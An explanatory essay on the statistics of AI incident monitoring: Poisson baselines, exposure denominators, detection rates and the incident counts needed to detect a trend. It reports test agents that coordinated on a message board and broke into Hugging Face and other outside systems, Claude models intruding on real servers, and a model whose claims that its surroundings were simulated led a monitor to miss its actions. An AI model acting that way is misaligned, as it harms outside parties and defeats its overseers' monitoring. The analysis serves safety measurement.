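# Baselines for monitoring rare AI incidents: how many events are needed to detect a trend, and what pooling data across developers adds

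## Incidents, rates and baselines

AI incident monitoring means recording events in which an AI system causes harm or does something seriously unauthorised, and tracking whether such events are becoming more or less frequent. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this kind of monitoring has helped make aviation, nuclear power and healthcare safer. Less data is available for AI: public databases that draw mostly on news reports, reports required by a few narrow laws, and whatever developers log themselves. Any of these records can serve as a warning only when compared with a baseline, which is the rate of incidents to expect if nothing has changed, together with its margin of error.

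If a developer records two serious incidents one year and five the next, the underlying rate of incidents may not have changed. The counts don't account for how much the developer's systems were used each year. Even if use was the same in both years, chance alone can produce a rise from two to five more easily than most people expect.

### From a count to a rate

For counting purposes, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or took a seriously unauthorised action, under a counting rule written in advance. Without one, a developer could decide what counts as serious after a bad month and produce almost any total it likes. A near miss is an event that could have caused such harm but didn't. For example, an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions on its own) tries to delete a customer's database, but a permission check stops it.

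Record-keepers define "incident" differently. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, reserves "AI incident" for events that lead to actual harm and calls events that could plausibly lead to harm "AI hazards". *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) classes near misses as hazards. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection that accepts submissions from anyone, uses a definition that covers "an alleged harm or near harm event". So an agent that enters a system without permission and breaks nothing might be an incident in one record and a hazard in another, and the developer's counts of two and five could be quite different depending on which definition it used.

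Exposure is the amount of activity in which an incident could have happened, measured in agent runs, conversations or miles driven, depending on the system. The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure. If a developer's agents had 2 incidents in one million runs in the first year and 5 in four million runs in the second, the rate fell from 2 to 1.25 per million runs even though the count rose.

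There is a third quantity, which is harder to see. Some incidents escape notice, and the share that somebody notices and records is the detection probability. Putting the pieces together, the count to expect in the record is:

recorded incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × detection probability

The number of recorded incidents can change with the incident rate per run, the number of runs, or the share of incidents detected. Suppose the developer doubled its agent runs and improved its logging, so that it caught 50% of incidents instead of 40%. The expected count would rise by a factor of 2 × 1.25 = 2.5, from two to five, even though the agents were no more dangerous per run. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) makes the same point about public reports. If they double in a year, systems may be failing more often, reporting or detection may have improved,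 or deployment may have doubled.

*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites raw counts of documented incidents (149 in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025) as evidence of accelerating harm. The counts are large enough that chance is a poor explanation for the rise, and growth in use and in press attention are much better ones. *The Watchtower Imperative* also argues that the figures are severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and the laws set high thresholds for reporting. That may well be right, but an undercount could produce or hide a rise only if it changed over time.

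*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) tries to compare incidents with usage and finds that usage is growing substantially faster, which would mean that incidents per unit of use are falling. The paper treats this result cautiously, noting that three annual figures can't establish a statistically significant trend and that its incident index mixes near misses with actual harms. A trend here means a lasting change in the underlying rate, and two or three yearly totals are weak evidence of one, even when the totals are large.

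### What luck does to a small count

Suppose exposure and detection stay fixed. The developer's agents make a million runs every year, and each run has a four-in-a-million chance of ending in an incident, independent of the other runs. There will be four incidents a year on average, but some years will have two or seven, and occasionally a year will have none.

The Poisson model gives the chance of each possible count. It is the standard model for events that are rare and independent of one another. If the expected number of events is μ, the chance of seeing exactly y of them is

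P(y) = e^(−μ) × μ^y / y!

where e is about 2.718 and y! means y × (y − 1) × … × 1. With μ = 4, years with seven or more incidents come up about 11% of the time, and years with one or none about 9% of the time. Nothing about the agents differs between those years.

In this model, the variance of a count (its average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean. For n yes-or-no trials that each have chance p, the variance is np(1 − p). When p is tiny, 1 − p is almost exactly 1, so the variance is about np, the expected count. The standard deviation, the usual measure of typical variation, is the square root of the variance. So the chance variation in a count is about the square root of the count, for example 4 give or take 2, or 100 give or take 10.

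Small counts vary more relative to their size than large ones. A count of 4 typically varies by about half its size, and a count of 100 by about a tenth. Larger variations are also common for small counts. With an average of 4 incidents a year, about one year in five falls outside the range from 2 to 6. Chance alone will produce 8 or more in about one year in twenty, whereas with an average of 100 it will essentially never produce 200.

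A model built for independent random events can also fit some things people do. Understanding Uncertainty's *A predictable pattern of murder?*, a page from a Cambridge University statistics project, applied it to homicides in London between April 2004 and March 2007. There were 483 over 1,095 days, an average of 0.44 a day. The model needs only that average to predict how many days should have no homicides, one homicide, and so on.

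| Homicides in a day | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days predicted | 705.2 | 310.3 | 68.3 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Days observed | 713 | 299 | 66 | 16 | 1 | 0 |

The overall pattern of murders is quite predictable, even though individual murders are not. When four people were killed in separate incidents on one day in July 2008, a BBC correspondent wondered if it was a statistical freak. By the project's calculation, such a day should occur about once every three years. A cluster of killings in Toronto caused similar alarm, which the police chief blamed on a soft justice system and some pundits blamed on cuts in social services. *Why randomness doesn't seem random* quotes a calculation from Rosenthal's book *Struck by Lightning* that a city averaging 1.5 homicides a week has a 1.4% chance of five in a given week, so such a week should occur about once every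 71 weeks.

AI records can be sparser than either. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents spread over 128 months, and 57% of those months had none. A Poisson model with the same average predicts 56%. One matching figure is a weak test of the model, especially as the miles driven surely changed over a decade. Still, it suggests that a month without incidents means little in a record this sparse, because more than half the months would have none even if the underlying rate never changed.

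Before fitting its model to the London figures, the project removed 13 victims of the July 2005 bombings because their deaths were a single cluster, not 13 unconnected events. McGill University's *intensity rates* (2022), a set of course notes on epidemiology, describes the same problem in aviation, where yearly numbers of plane crashes come closer to a Poisson pattern than yearly numbers of people killed in them, since one crash kills many people at once. A faulty model release that reaches thousands of customers on the same day could easily cause AI incidents to cluster in the same way. Clustering makes counts vary more than a Poisson model predicts, which statisticians call overdispersion. Where it exists, the square-root rule understates how far a count can swing by chance.

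### The baseline has a margin of error too

The developer's baseline for a normal year is a rough guess because it comes from only two events, whereas London's statisticians had 483 events from which to estimate a normal day.

The McGill notes tabulate the range of true averages that are reasonably compatible with an observed count (the 95% confidence interval). For a count of 2 the range is 0.24 to 7.22, so a developer that saw two incidents last year might have a true average of one every four years, or of seven a year. For a count of 5 the range is 1.62 to 11.67, and even for 10 it is 4.80 to 18.39. Dividing by exposure gives the range for the rate. If the developer had two incidents in one million runs in the first year and five in four million in the second, the range is 0.24 to 7.2 per million runs for the first year and 0.4 to 2.9 for the second. The apparent fall in the rate from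 2 to 1.25 per million runs is no better established than the apparent rise in the count from two to five.

If exposure, detection and the underlying rate were the same in both years, each of the seven incidents was equally likely to fall in either year, like a coin toss. Seven tosses split five to two, or more unevenly, about 45% of the time. The record therefore gives almost no reason to think that anything changed, but it doesn't show that things stayed the same either, because a true doubling would often look just like this. If the developer had known that its long-run average was exactly two incidents a year, a year with five or more would be more suspicious, with a chance of about 5%. The difference between 45% and 5% is a rough measure of how much a solid baseline would help the developer.

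Even with a reliable baseline, a rate based on a very small count is uncertain. The McGill notes give an example that was reported under the headline "Leukemia rate triples near Nuke Plant". Researchers had found two cases of childhood leukaemia near the Douglas Point nuclear station in Ontario, 3.5 times the 0.57 expected from province-wide rates, which are based on far more cases. But if the local rate were normal, two or more cases would still occur by chance 11% of the time, and the range for the true ratio runs from 0.4 (less than half the normal rate) to 12.7. In *Data Suppression and Working with Small Numbers*, North Carolina's health department (NCDHHS) calls a count small when it is below about ten and warns that rates based on such counts can be unstable.

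A baseline is the level that usually occurs, which may not be the level anyone wants. *Level of disease*, a teaching page from Microbiology Class, explains that the desired level of an infection may be zero, but the baseline is the observed level. Similarly, a developer that consistently has four serious incidents a year has a baseline of four a year, though it may have good reason to want fewer.

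### Which questions need a baseline

Much incident work doesn't require a rate or a baseline. To find out what went wrong in a particular case, an investigator goes through the logs and works out what the agent did and which safeguard failed, so that somebody can fix it. Some events also deserve a response the first time they happen. For example, World Health Organization rules require a country to report even a single case of smallpox, regardless of how many cases there have been recently.

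Estimating how often something happens is a different task, which requires a count, a measure of exposure and a margin of error. The resulting estimate is the baseline. To find out whether the frequency is changing, an analyst must compare that baseline with data from a later period, which has its own margin of error. Sidhu and colleagues make a similar distinction between the causal analysis of a single incident and the analysis of many incidents together, and they treat forecasts of future frequency as an extension of the latter.

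The change question arises in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), which uses ten incidents to test a set of criteria for deciding which AI incidents should go up to higher authorities. Among other things, the paper proposes that regulators react to abnormal changes in the rate of an ongoing harm, not merely to its presence. It says that few AI incidents have been recorded and that private developers hold most of the high-volume data, so reliable baselines will need sustained data collection and, "likely, cross-developer aggregation". It doesn't calculate how many events a baseline needs or how much aggregation would add.

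The square-root rule makes the claim plausible. Independent Poisson counts add up to another Poisson count, so five developers that each expect four incidents a year would together expect 20, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. Chance variation falls from half of the expected count for one developer to less than a quarter for all five together. This assumes that the five count the same things in the same way and that any change affects all of them, neither of which is obvious.

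But the claim also runs together two problems that seem to me worth keeping apart, if only because they afflict different harms.

The first problem is access to data. The ongoing harms that Gomez and colleagues discuss, such as psychological harm to chatbot users, are not rare. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal ideation. With counts that large, chance variation matters little. OpenAI could build a baseline for its own product without anyone else's data, provided it kept its definition of a risk factor fixed. Outsiders mostly need to see the figures and be able to compare them with other companies' figures.

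The second problem, scarcity, affects serious, discrete incidents like those in the opening example. A developer that had two one year and five the next has only seven to analyze, and searching all its logs will add more only if it finds incidents that nobody had noticed.

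## Choosing what to count and what to divide by

A developer that wants more incidents to analyse can search its old logs, as Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, did in the summer of 2026. How many it finds will depend partly on how serious an event must be to count, whether it must have harmed anyone, which parts of the developer's work are searched, and whether a repeated failure is one incident or two. The developer also has to choose what to divide the count by. Most of these choices could reasonably go either way, but a baseline is useful only if the choices stay the same from one year to the next.

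### The counting rule

The severity threshold can determine whether there are any events to count. Sidhu and colleagues compare several legal definitions, including the EU AI Act's, under which a "serious incident" must lead to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A developer that used this threshold for its own records would log events that nearly everyone agrees are serious, but it might go years between them. A lower threshold captures more events but leads to more disagreement about which ones to include.

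Vague thresholds also make it hard to count incidents consistently. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that a very wide search of its records had found no incidents "of similar or worse severity" beyond the four it already knew about. Outsiders can't apply that threshold, because they don't know how much milder an event had to be for Anthropic to leave it out. A rule such as "an agent got into a system whose owner hadn't agreed to it" would be easier to apply to next year's logs, or to another company's.

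The definition of an incident also has to specify whether harm must have occurred. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around the same time, agents tampered with a component that OpenAI's other test runs could have picked up, though OpenAI found no evidence that any of them did. The tampering would count under a rule that includes seriously unauthorised actions, but not under one that requires harm.

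The rule must also define which stages of a model's development and use it covers. All the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents in this section happened during training or testing. Sidhu and colleagues limit their discussion of monitoring to systems already in public use, and a record with that scope would exclude all of these incidents. Test incidents seem worth counting, but separately, because developers switch off some safeguards when they test a model's hacking ability.

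The count also depends on whose tests are included. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported from its own testing. Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the institute had deliberately let it access. Anthropic treats this incident separately from its own four. Including every test of an Anthropic model, whoever ran it, would bring the count to five.

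Repeated failures are harder to count. Sidhu and colleagues list it as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The AI Incident Database partly answers this with "variants", which McGregor, Paeth and Lam introduced in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) because they expected some systems to produce very large numbers of harms. A variant is a new event with the same causes as a known incident, similar harms and the same AI system. By this rule, four break-ins by one model at one company, through the same faulty test, would be one incident with three variants, but if four different models had done it, there would be four incidents. The OECD's incident monitor sometimes groups more together. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers three Anthropic incidents involving three different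 models and three different organisations.

### One breach, counted four ways

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began a round of hacking tests that launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged messages on an improvised board. About 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face. The number of incidents in this case depends on what is counted as one incident.

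| Unit | Count | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1 | Are serious incidents becoming more frequent? |
| Agent | about 700 | How widely does the behaviour spread among agents? |
| Victim | 1 to 4 | Who suffered harm, and whom should OpenAI tell? |
| Root cause | 1 or several | What needs fixing? |

For a baseline, the attack is usually the right unit to count. The Poisson model assumes that events are independent, and these agents did not act independently. They read each other's messages, handed out tasks and joined the attack over several hours as word spread. Counting each agent would make the record seem to contain far more information than it does, and could even reverse a trend. If a developer had five unconnected attacks last year, each involving one agent, and a single 700-agent breach this year, the number of attacks would fall from 5 to 1 while the number of agents involved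 would rise from 5 to 700.

Even a count of attacks needs a rule about where one ends and the next begins. According to OpenAI, agents in an earlier run of the same tests took over an internal software service on 26 June, and their activity knocked it out on 4 July. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, and the Hugging Face breach followed. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model regained control of the service using material the earlier agents had left behind. These events could count as one incident or three. A developer might count a later event as part of an earlier one if it depended on what the earlier agents had done. That rule would probably make the 19 July event part of the breach, but the June takeover is harder to place because OpenAI had already found it and taken the service offline.

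The agent count is useful for studying behaviour, but it then needs its own denominator. About 58% of the agents that used the message board joined the attack, compared with at most a few per cent of all the agents that OpenAI launched. The first figure is closer to the chance that an agent joins once it meets others that are cheating. It is probably an underestimate, because METR found that the vast majority of the agents active on the board at the height of the attack were taking part. The second figure also depends on how many agents found the board.

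The number of victims depends on who qualifies as one. Hugging Face clearly does. OpenAI reports that its agents also used a storage service customer's account and broke into an application someone was running on the cloud platform Modal. That makes three outside parties, or four victims with OpenAI's own systems. Including each user whose exposed credentials the agents used would raise the total further.

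Root causes are the hardest to count. METR found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by mistake. OpenAI also lists software flaws, weak monitoring and a model trained to be highly persistent. An engineer needs the whole list, but its length depends on how finely investigators divide the causes, and it can change as they learn more. In July, Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' behaviour (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). By September, it had decided that the models' recklessness and their habit of reading evidence in whatever way justified carrying on were also to blame, which raised the number of things to fix but not the number of attacks.

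### Three in 141,006, then four in 481 million

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and had found three incidents by the next day. The review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, a Claude model got into the real systems of an outside organisation. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it available. Four of the six runs involved the same organisation, and Anthropic counts those four as one incident.

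Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 2 per 100,000. In September Anthropic reported four incidents, comprising seven runs, after searching about 481 million transcripts, which is about 8 per billion. Anthropic had found one more incident, but the second rate is lower by a factor of about 2,500 because the denominator is so much larger. Comparing the two rates would therefore give the false impression that incidents had become rarer.

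The usual margin of error doesn't reveal this, because it accounts for chance but not for differences in what the denominators measure. For three incidents in 141,006 runs, the 95% range is about 0.4 to 6 per 100,000. For four in 481 million, it is about 2 to 21 per billion. These ranges are so far apart that a statistical test would show a huge and highly significant fall, even though the two denominators measure different things.

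The 481 million transcripts included everything from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team (the group that probes its models for dangerous abilities), along with training environments, logs of agents working under other agents, and many tests unrelated to hacking. Anthropic first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, which are a third possible denominator.

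| Divide by | Incidents | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|
| 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet | 3 | 21 |
| 9.2 million transcripts flagged for review | 4 | 0.4 |
| 481 million transcripts searched | 4 | 0.008 |

The 481 million transcripts searched make a poor denominator. Most of them probably shouldn't count as exposure, since a model with no route to the internet can't break into a stranger's server. Searching them was still sensible, because a search for missed incidents should be as wide as possible, and Anthropic had already been wrong once about where its models could reach the internet.

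The 141,006 runs are closer to real exposure, but that figure is incomplete too. Anthropic had so many transcripts and wanted to disclose so quickly that it used AI agents to search for the relevant ones, and they missed a batch that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August, while assembling transcripts for METR. The missing batch contained the fourth incident, from January, so the July figures left out both an incident and some of the exposure. The corrected rate is higher than the July rate if the batch contained fewer than about 47,000 runs, and lower if it contained more.

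All four incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, Irregular, and involved the same kind of misconfiguration. Dividing by only the number of runs in those faulty tests would give a higher rate, but it would measure only how often Claude breaks into real systems when someone tells it to attack a target, says it has no internet access, and leaves that access open by mistake.

Anthropic later built a simulation of roughly that situation and ran it 150 times. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and a newer model, Claude Opus 5, did so in 31%. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably inflated, because the software running the simulation actively tries to provoke bad behaviour. Even so, the distance between 82% and 8 per billion shows how much of an incident rate can come from the situations a model meets. It helps to split the rate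 in two:

incidents per run = share of runs with dangerous conditions × chance of an incident under those conditions

Taken at face value, the simulated figures imply that replacing Mythos 5 with Opus 5 would cut the second term from 82% to 31%. If dangerous conditions became three times as common over the same period, the developer would still have more incidents than before (3 × 31% is 93%, compared with 82%). Anthropic says it doesn't know how often such conditions arise when people use its models.

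Neither the July rate nor the September rate applies to ordinary use, because the models in the tests had instructions to attack something and ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released models. Anthropic believes such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and it found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the first three incidents. This is reasonable evidence that the rate in ordinary use is lower, but to measure that rate, Anthropic would need to count incidents in a known amount of customer use, with a search that can find them there.

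### Runs, hours or decisions

Miles driven are an obvious unit of exposure for self-driving cars, but most AI systems have no unit as obvious. Santoro considers three denominators for AI in hospitals, each of which gives a different rate for the same set of harms. The first is every output a model produces, but a single hospital stay can generate hundreds of outputs that no doctor ever looks at. The second is the clinical decisions in which a doctor responded to an AI recommendation. This is closer to what matters, but most electronic health records don't mark those decisions. The third is every patient visit in which an AI system was active, which is easy to estimate but treats trivial involvement the same as decisive involvement.

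Agents pose a similar problem because their runs vary widely in length. The seven runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A rate per run, which counts a ten-minute task the same as a 34-hour one, is useful to a customer who wants to know the risk of handing over a task, but it misleads an analyst who wants to know whether agents are becoming better behaved. Suppose a developer's agents make a million runs a year, averaging one hour each, and cause four incidents. The next year they make a million runs averaging three hours and cause twelve. The rate per run has tripled, although the rate per hour hasn't changed. As agents take on longer work, the rate per run will tend to rise even if the rate per hour stays the same, so developers should record both runs and hours if they can.

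The mix of tasks also affects the incident rate. According to METR, the designers of OpenAI's hacking test estimated that 30% to 40% of its tasks were impossible by the intended route, and these impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. If OpenAI removed them, its incident rate would probably fall even if it kept the same models. That would be a real improvement in safety, but little evidence of a change in the agents themselves. Recording exposure separately for each stage and type of task makes it possible to distinguish changes in the tasks from changes in the agents.

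Even the number of runs overstates exposure when agents can influence one another. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, but once they could communicate, their chances of attacking Hugging Face were no longer independent. For an attack like this, the whole round of testing is closer to one opportunity than to tens of thousands.

### Incidents that nobody noticed

For a developer searching its own logs, detection probability is coverage (the share of relevant activity it searched) multiplied by the hit rate (the share of incidents in that activity that the search caught). Suppose ten incidents occur every year. In the first year, the developer's monitors cover half of its runs and catch 60% of the incidents there, so it detects 30% of all incidents and records three. In the second year, it extends the same monitors to every run and detects 60%, so its count doubles to six even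 though the agents behaved no differently.

Anthropic's first search missed a batch of transcripts. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that a scan of that batch found the January incident, so there is no sign that the first search had examined that transcript and failed to flag it.

The hit rate is harder to know. The September search found all four known incidents again, but that is a small test. A search that caught only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The test may also have been easy, since Anthropic knew what those four incidents looked like when it designed the search.

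More worryingly, when Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors over the first three incidents, the monitor would probably have missed the one involving Mythos 5. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions there. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor, itself an AI model, treated this as true. When Anthropic hid the model's written reasoning from the monitor, the share of flagged actions rose to about 50%. The hit rate can therefore differ from model to model, so recorded incidents could fall even as actual incidents rise if a new model writes more convincing justifications for its actions.

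People catch incidents that monitors miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That percentage includes only incidents that were noticed, so it can't show how many were missed entirely.

Victims are one source of such reports, though an unreliable one. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as an ordinary customer worried about its own data, and found evidence only on 20 July that its agents were responsible. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had traced suspicious activity to the hacking tests and advised that there was no need to stop the tests. In Anthropic's case, the two organisations it reached in July hadn't noticed anything. A public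 record that relied on victims would have included OpenAI's incident and missed at least two of Anthropic's.

Companies are also hard to compare because they search differently. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* suggests that few other developers could run a search on that scale. If so, a developer with no incidents on record may be safer than Anthropic, or it may have searched less.

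### What to log

Every incident needs at least two dates, when it happened and when someone discovered it. In July 2026 Anthropic found its first three incidents, which date from April onwards, and in August it found a fourth, which dates from January. A chart by discovery date would show nothing for the first half of 2026 and then four incidents in July and August, while a chart by event date would start in January. The chart by event date is the one to use for a trend, with a warning that counts for the latest months will be too low because the developer hasn't yet found everything that happened in them. Some dates will be guesses, and Sidhu and colleagues suggest marking each entry in a report as known, estimated or unknown.

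The log should also record which monitor and version the developer used to search for incidents, what it looked for and what triggered a human review. For each stage, the log should include how many runs took place, how many the developer searched and which it left out. Each entry should record how the incident came to light, whether through a live monitor, a later search, an employee or a victim. According to The Decoder, METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the most serious ones in depth.

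METR's work on the Hugging Face breach includes a good example of a coverage check. To find out how much of the agents' activity its collection of about 1,300 transcripts captured, METR took 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. It concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. The sample doesn't have to be large. If a developer can trace all 100 items in a random sample, the share missing from its records is probably below 3%.

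To check the hit rate, a developer can plant realistic examples of incidents in its logs and see how many the search finds. It should also keep old transcripts so it can run a new search over an earlier period. The developer that recorded three incidents in one year and six in the next, after extending its monitors to every run, could run the same monitors over all of the first year's transcripts. If it finds about six there too, the apparent doubling came from better detection. If it still finds only three, better detection doesn't explain the rise, though with counts this small chance still might.

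## How many incidents are needed to detect a change

A developer might record three incidents in one year and six in the next. Even if the underlying rate had not changed, nine incidents would split six to three, or more unevenly, about half the time, as nine coin tosses do. The developer would need about 69 incidents across the two years to have a good chance of recognising a true doubling.

The example from here on is a developer whose agents make a million runs and cause four qualifying incidents a year. This developer would need almost six years to build a baseline and, if the rate then doubled, almost six more to confirm the change. These figures assume that incidents follow the Poisson model and that the counting rule, exposure and detection probability stay fixed throughout.

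### What a record with no incidents rules out

Suppose a developer's agents have made E runs without a single incident. If the true rate is r per run, the expected number of incidents is rE, and the Poisson chance of seeing none is e^(−rE). The higher the rate, the harder it is to explain an empty record as luck. The chance falls to 5% when

e^(−rE) = 0.05, so rE = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/E

After a million runs with no incidents, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3 incidents per million runs. To lower the bound below 1 per million, the developer would need three million runs with no incidents.

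*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons when some were reporting no deaths from keyhole operations. It applies the rule to any series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has operated on 60 people without a death can't exclude a death rate of 5%.

For AI incidents, the bound also depends on the share of incidents that monitors detect. If a developer's monitors catch half of all incidents, the expected number in the record is rE/2, so the bound doubles to 6/E. The bound also assumes that runs are independent, but those of OpenAI's communicating agents were not.

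Bounds from several records with no incidents shouldn't be added. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining probabilities compounds the rule's pessimism. If a developer tracks ten types of incident over the same million runs and sees none of any type, adding the ten bounds gives 30 per million. But the ten types together also had no incidents in a million runs, so the bound on their combined rate is still 3 per million.

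A record with no incidents is easy to misread when there were few opportunities for one to occur. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI model's tools failed at random at rates the experimenters had set. At the three lowest rates, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, the experiment had 90 batches of at most 50 trials each, and none of them had a failure. Even at 1 in 1,000, a batch of 50 trials has a 95% chance of having no failures. The experiment hadn't run long enough to produce any failures to study at these rates, but a chart of the results would look as if the effect under study had vanished.

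Safety tests have the same weakness. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a test of 520 prompts that produces no harmful outputs, and calculates how strongly this favours a harm rate of 1 in 2,000 over 1 in 1,000. A clean result is 77% as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so it barely distinguishes the two rates. By the paper's formula, a clean result would favour the lower rate by 20 to 1 only after about 6,000 prompts. But even a model with the lower rate would produce three harmful outputs on average in 6,000 prompts, and would produce none only about 5% of the time. Waiting for a clean record is therefore a poor way to show that a rate has halved. It's usually better to count the harms that occur and put a margin of error on the count.

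### The margin of error of a baseline

The same reasoning gives a 95% range for any count. *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable*, a set of tables hosted by McGill University, defines the lower end as the true average at which a count at least as high as the one observed would occur 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the true average at which a count at least as low as the one observed would occur 2.5% of the time. If the developer counts four incidents, the range is 1.09 to 10.24.

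Both ends of the interval can be calculated directly from the chi-square distribution, which most statistical software includes. For a count of c, the lower end is half the 2.5th percentile of the chi-square distribution with 2c degrees of freedom, and the upper end is half the 97.5th percentile with 2(c + 1) degrees of freedom. For a count of zero, this gives an upper end of 3.69. The rule of three gives 3.00 because it puts the whole 5% at the upper end, which makes sense when the count can't go any lower.

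The table applies these ranges to the developer in the running example, supposing that it records exactly its average of four incidents a year.

| Incidents recorded | 95% range for the expected count | Years of recording | Range for the annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 | 1 | 1.1 to 10.2 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 2.5 | 1.9 to 7.4 |
| 23 | 14.6 to 34.5 | 5.75 | 2.5 to 6.0 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 | 25 | 3.2 to 4.9 |

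After one year, the developer can't tell whether its normal rate is one incident a year or ten. Precision then improves slowly, because halving the range of plausible rates takes roughly four times as many incidents. Only the 100-incident baseline, which takes 25 years to collect, estimates the rate to within about a quarter of its value.

More exposure doesn't help detect a change unless it brings more incidents. *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (2025) used simulations to measure the power of several statistical tests, meaning how often they detected a real relationship between a rare outcome and another variable. Power improved when the number of rare events increased, but not when that number stayed fixed and the rest of the sample grew. Widening its search to 481 million transcripts let Anthropic be more confident that it hadn't missed much, but it added only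 one incident that could help detect a trend.

### Comparing two periods

To tell whether its incident rate has changed, a developer has to compare two uncertain counts, one from before the possible change and one from after. *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means* (Krishnamoorthy and Thomson, 2004) describes the standard method, which dates from 1940. The method treats the total number of incidents as fixed and uses only how they divide between the two periods.

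Suppose exposure is the same in both periods and the later rate is R times the earlier one. If the earlier period has an expected count of μ, the later one has an expected count of Rμ. Any particular incident then falls in the later period with probability

p = Rμ / (μ + Rμ) = R / (1 + R)

The baseline rate μ cancels out, so the developer doesn't need to know it. If the rate hasn't changed, R is 1 and p is ½, as in a fair coin toss. If the rate has doubled, R is 2 and p is ⅔. Testing whether the rate has risen is therefore equivalent to testing whether a coin is biased, with one toss per incident.

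The developer must choose two error rates before it can work out how many tosses it needs. The first is the chance of a false alarm, meaning a signal of change when the underlying rate hasn't changed. Researchers usually set it at 5%, split equally between false rises and false falls (a two-sided test). The second is the chance of missing a real change, which they usually set at 20%, giving the test 80% power.

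With n incidents and no change, the share that falls in the later period averages ½ and has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). For a 5% false-alarm rate, the developer should declare a rise only when the share is more than 1.96 standard deviations above ½. If the rate has really changed, the share averages p instead, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). To clear the threshold 80% of the time, this new average must be 0.84 standard deviations above it. Putting the two conditions together gives

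p − ½ = [1.96/2 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))] / √n

Solving for n, and writing z(α/2) and z(β) in place of 1.96 and 0.84 so that other error rates can go in, gives the general formula:

n ≈ [z(α/2)/2 + z(β) × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − ½)²

For a doubling, p − ½ is ⅙ and the expression in square brackets is about 1.38, so n is about 68.2, which rounds up to 69. On average, 23 of those incidents would fall before the change and 46 after it.

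The formula approximates the binomial distribution with a smooth bell curve, so it slightly underestimates how many incidents are needed. The table therefore also gives the smallest total at which an exact binomial test reaches 80% power. The last column, based on the formula's total, shows how long each of the two periods must be if the developer starts from four incidents a year.

| Later rate ÷ earlier rate | Total incidents (formula) | Before / after | Total incidents (exact test) | Years in each period |
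|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 634 | 282 / 352 | 641 | 70 |
| 1.5 | 194 | 78 / 116 | 199 | 19 |
| 2 | 69 | 23 / 46 | 72 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 29 | 7 / 22 | 30 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 16 | 3 / 13 | 17 | 0.7 |

The required total depends heavily on the size of the change. The developer could probably recognise a fivefold rise within a year and a half of starting its records, but a 25% rise would take 140 years. The table also applies to improvements, so detecting a halved rate takes the same 69 incidents, with 46 before the change and 23 after. Starting from four incidents a year, a developer would need eleven and a half years of records before introducing a safety measure and another eleven and a half years afterwards to confirm that it had worked.

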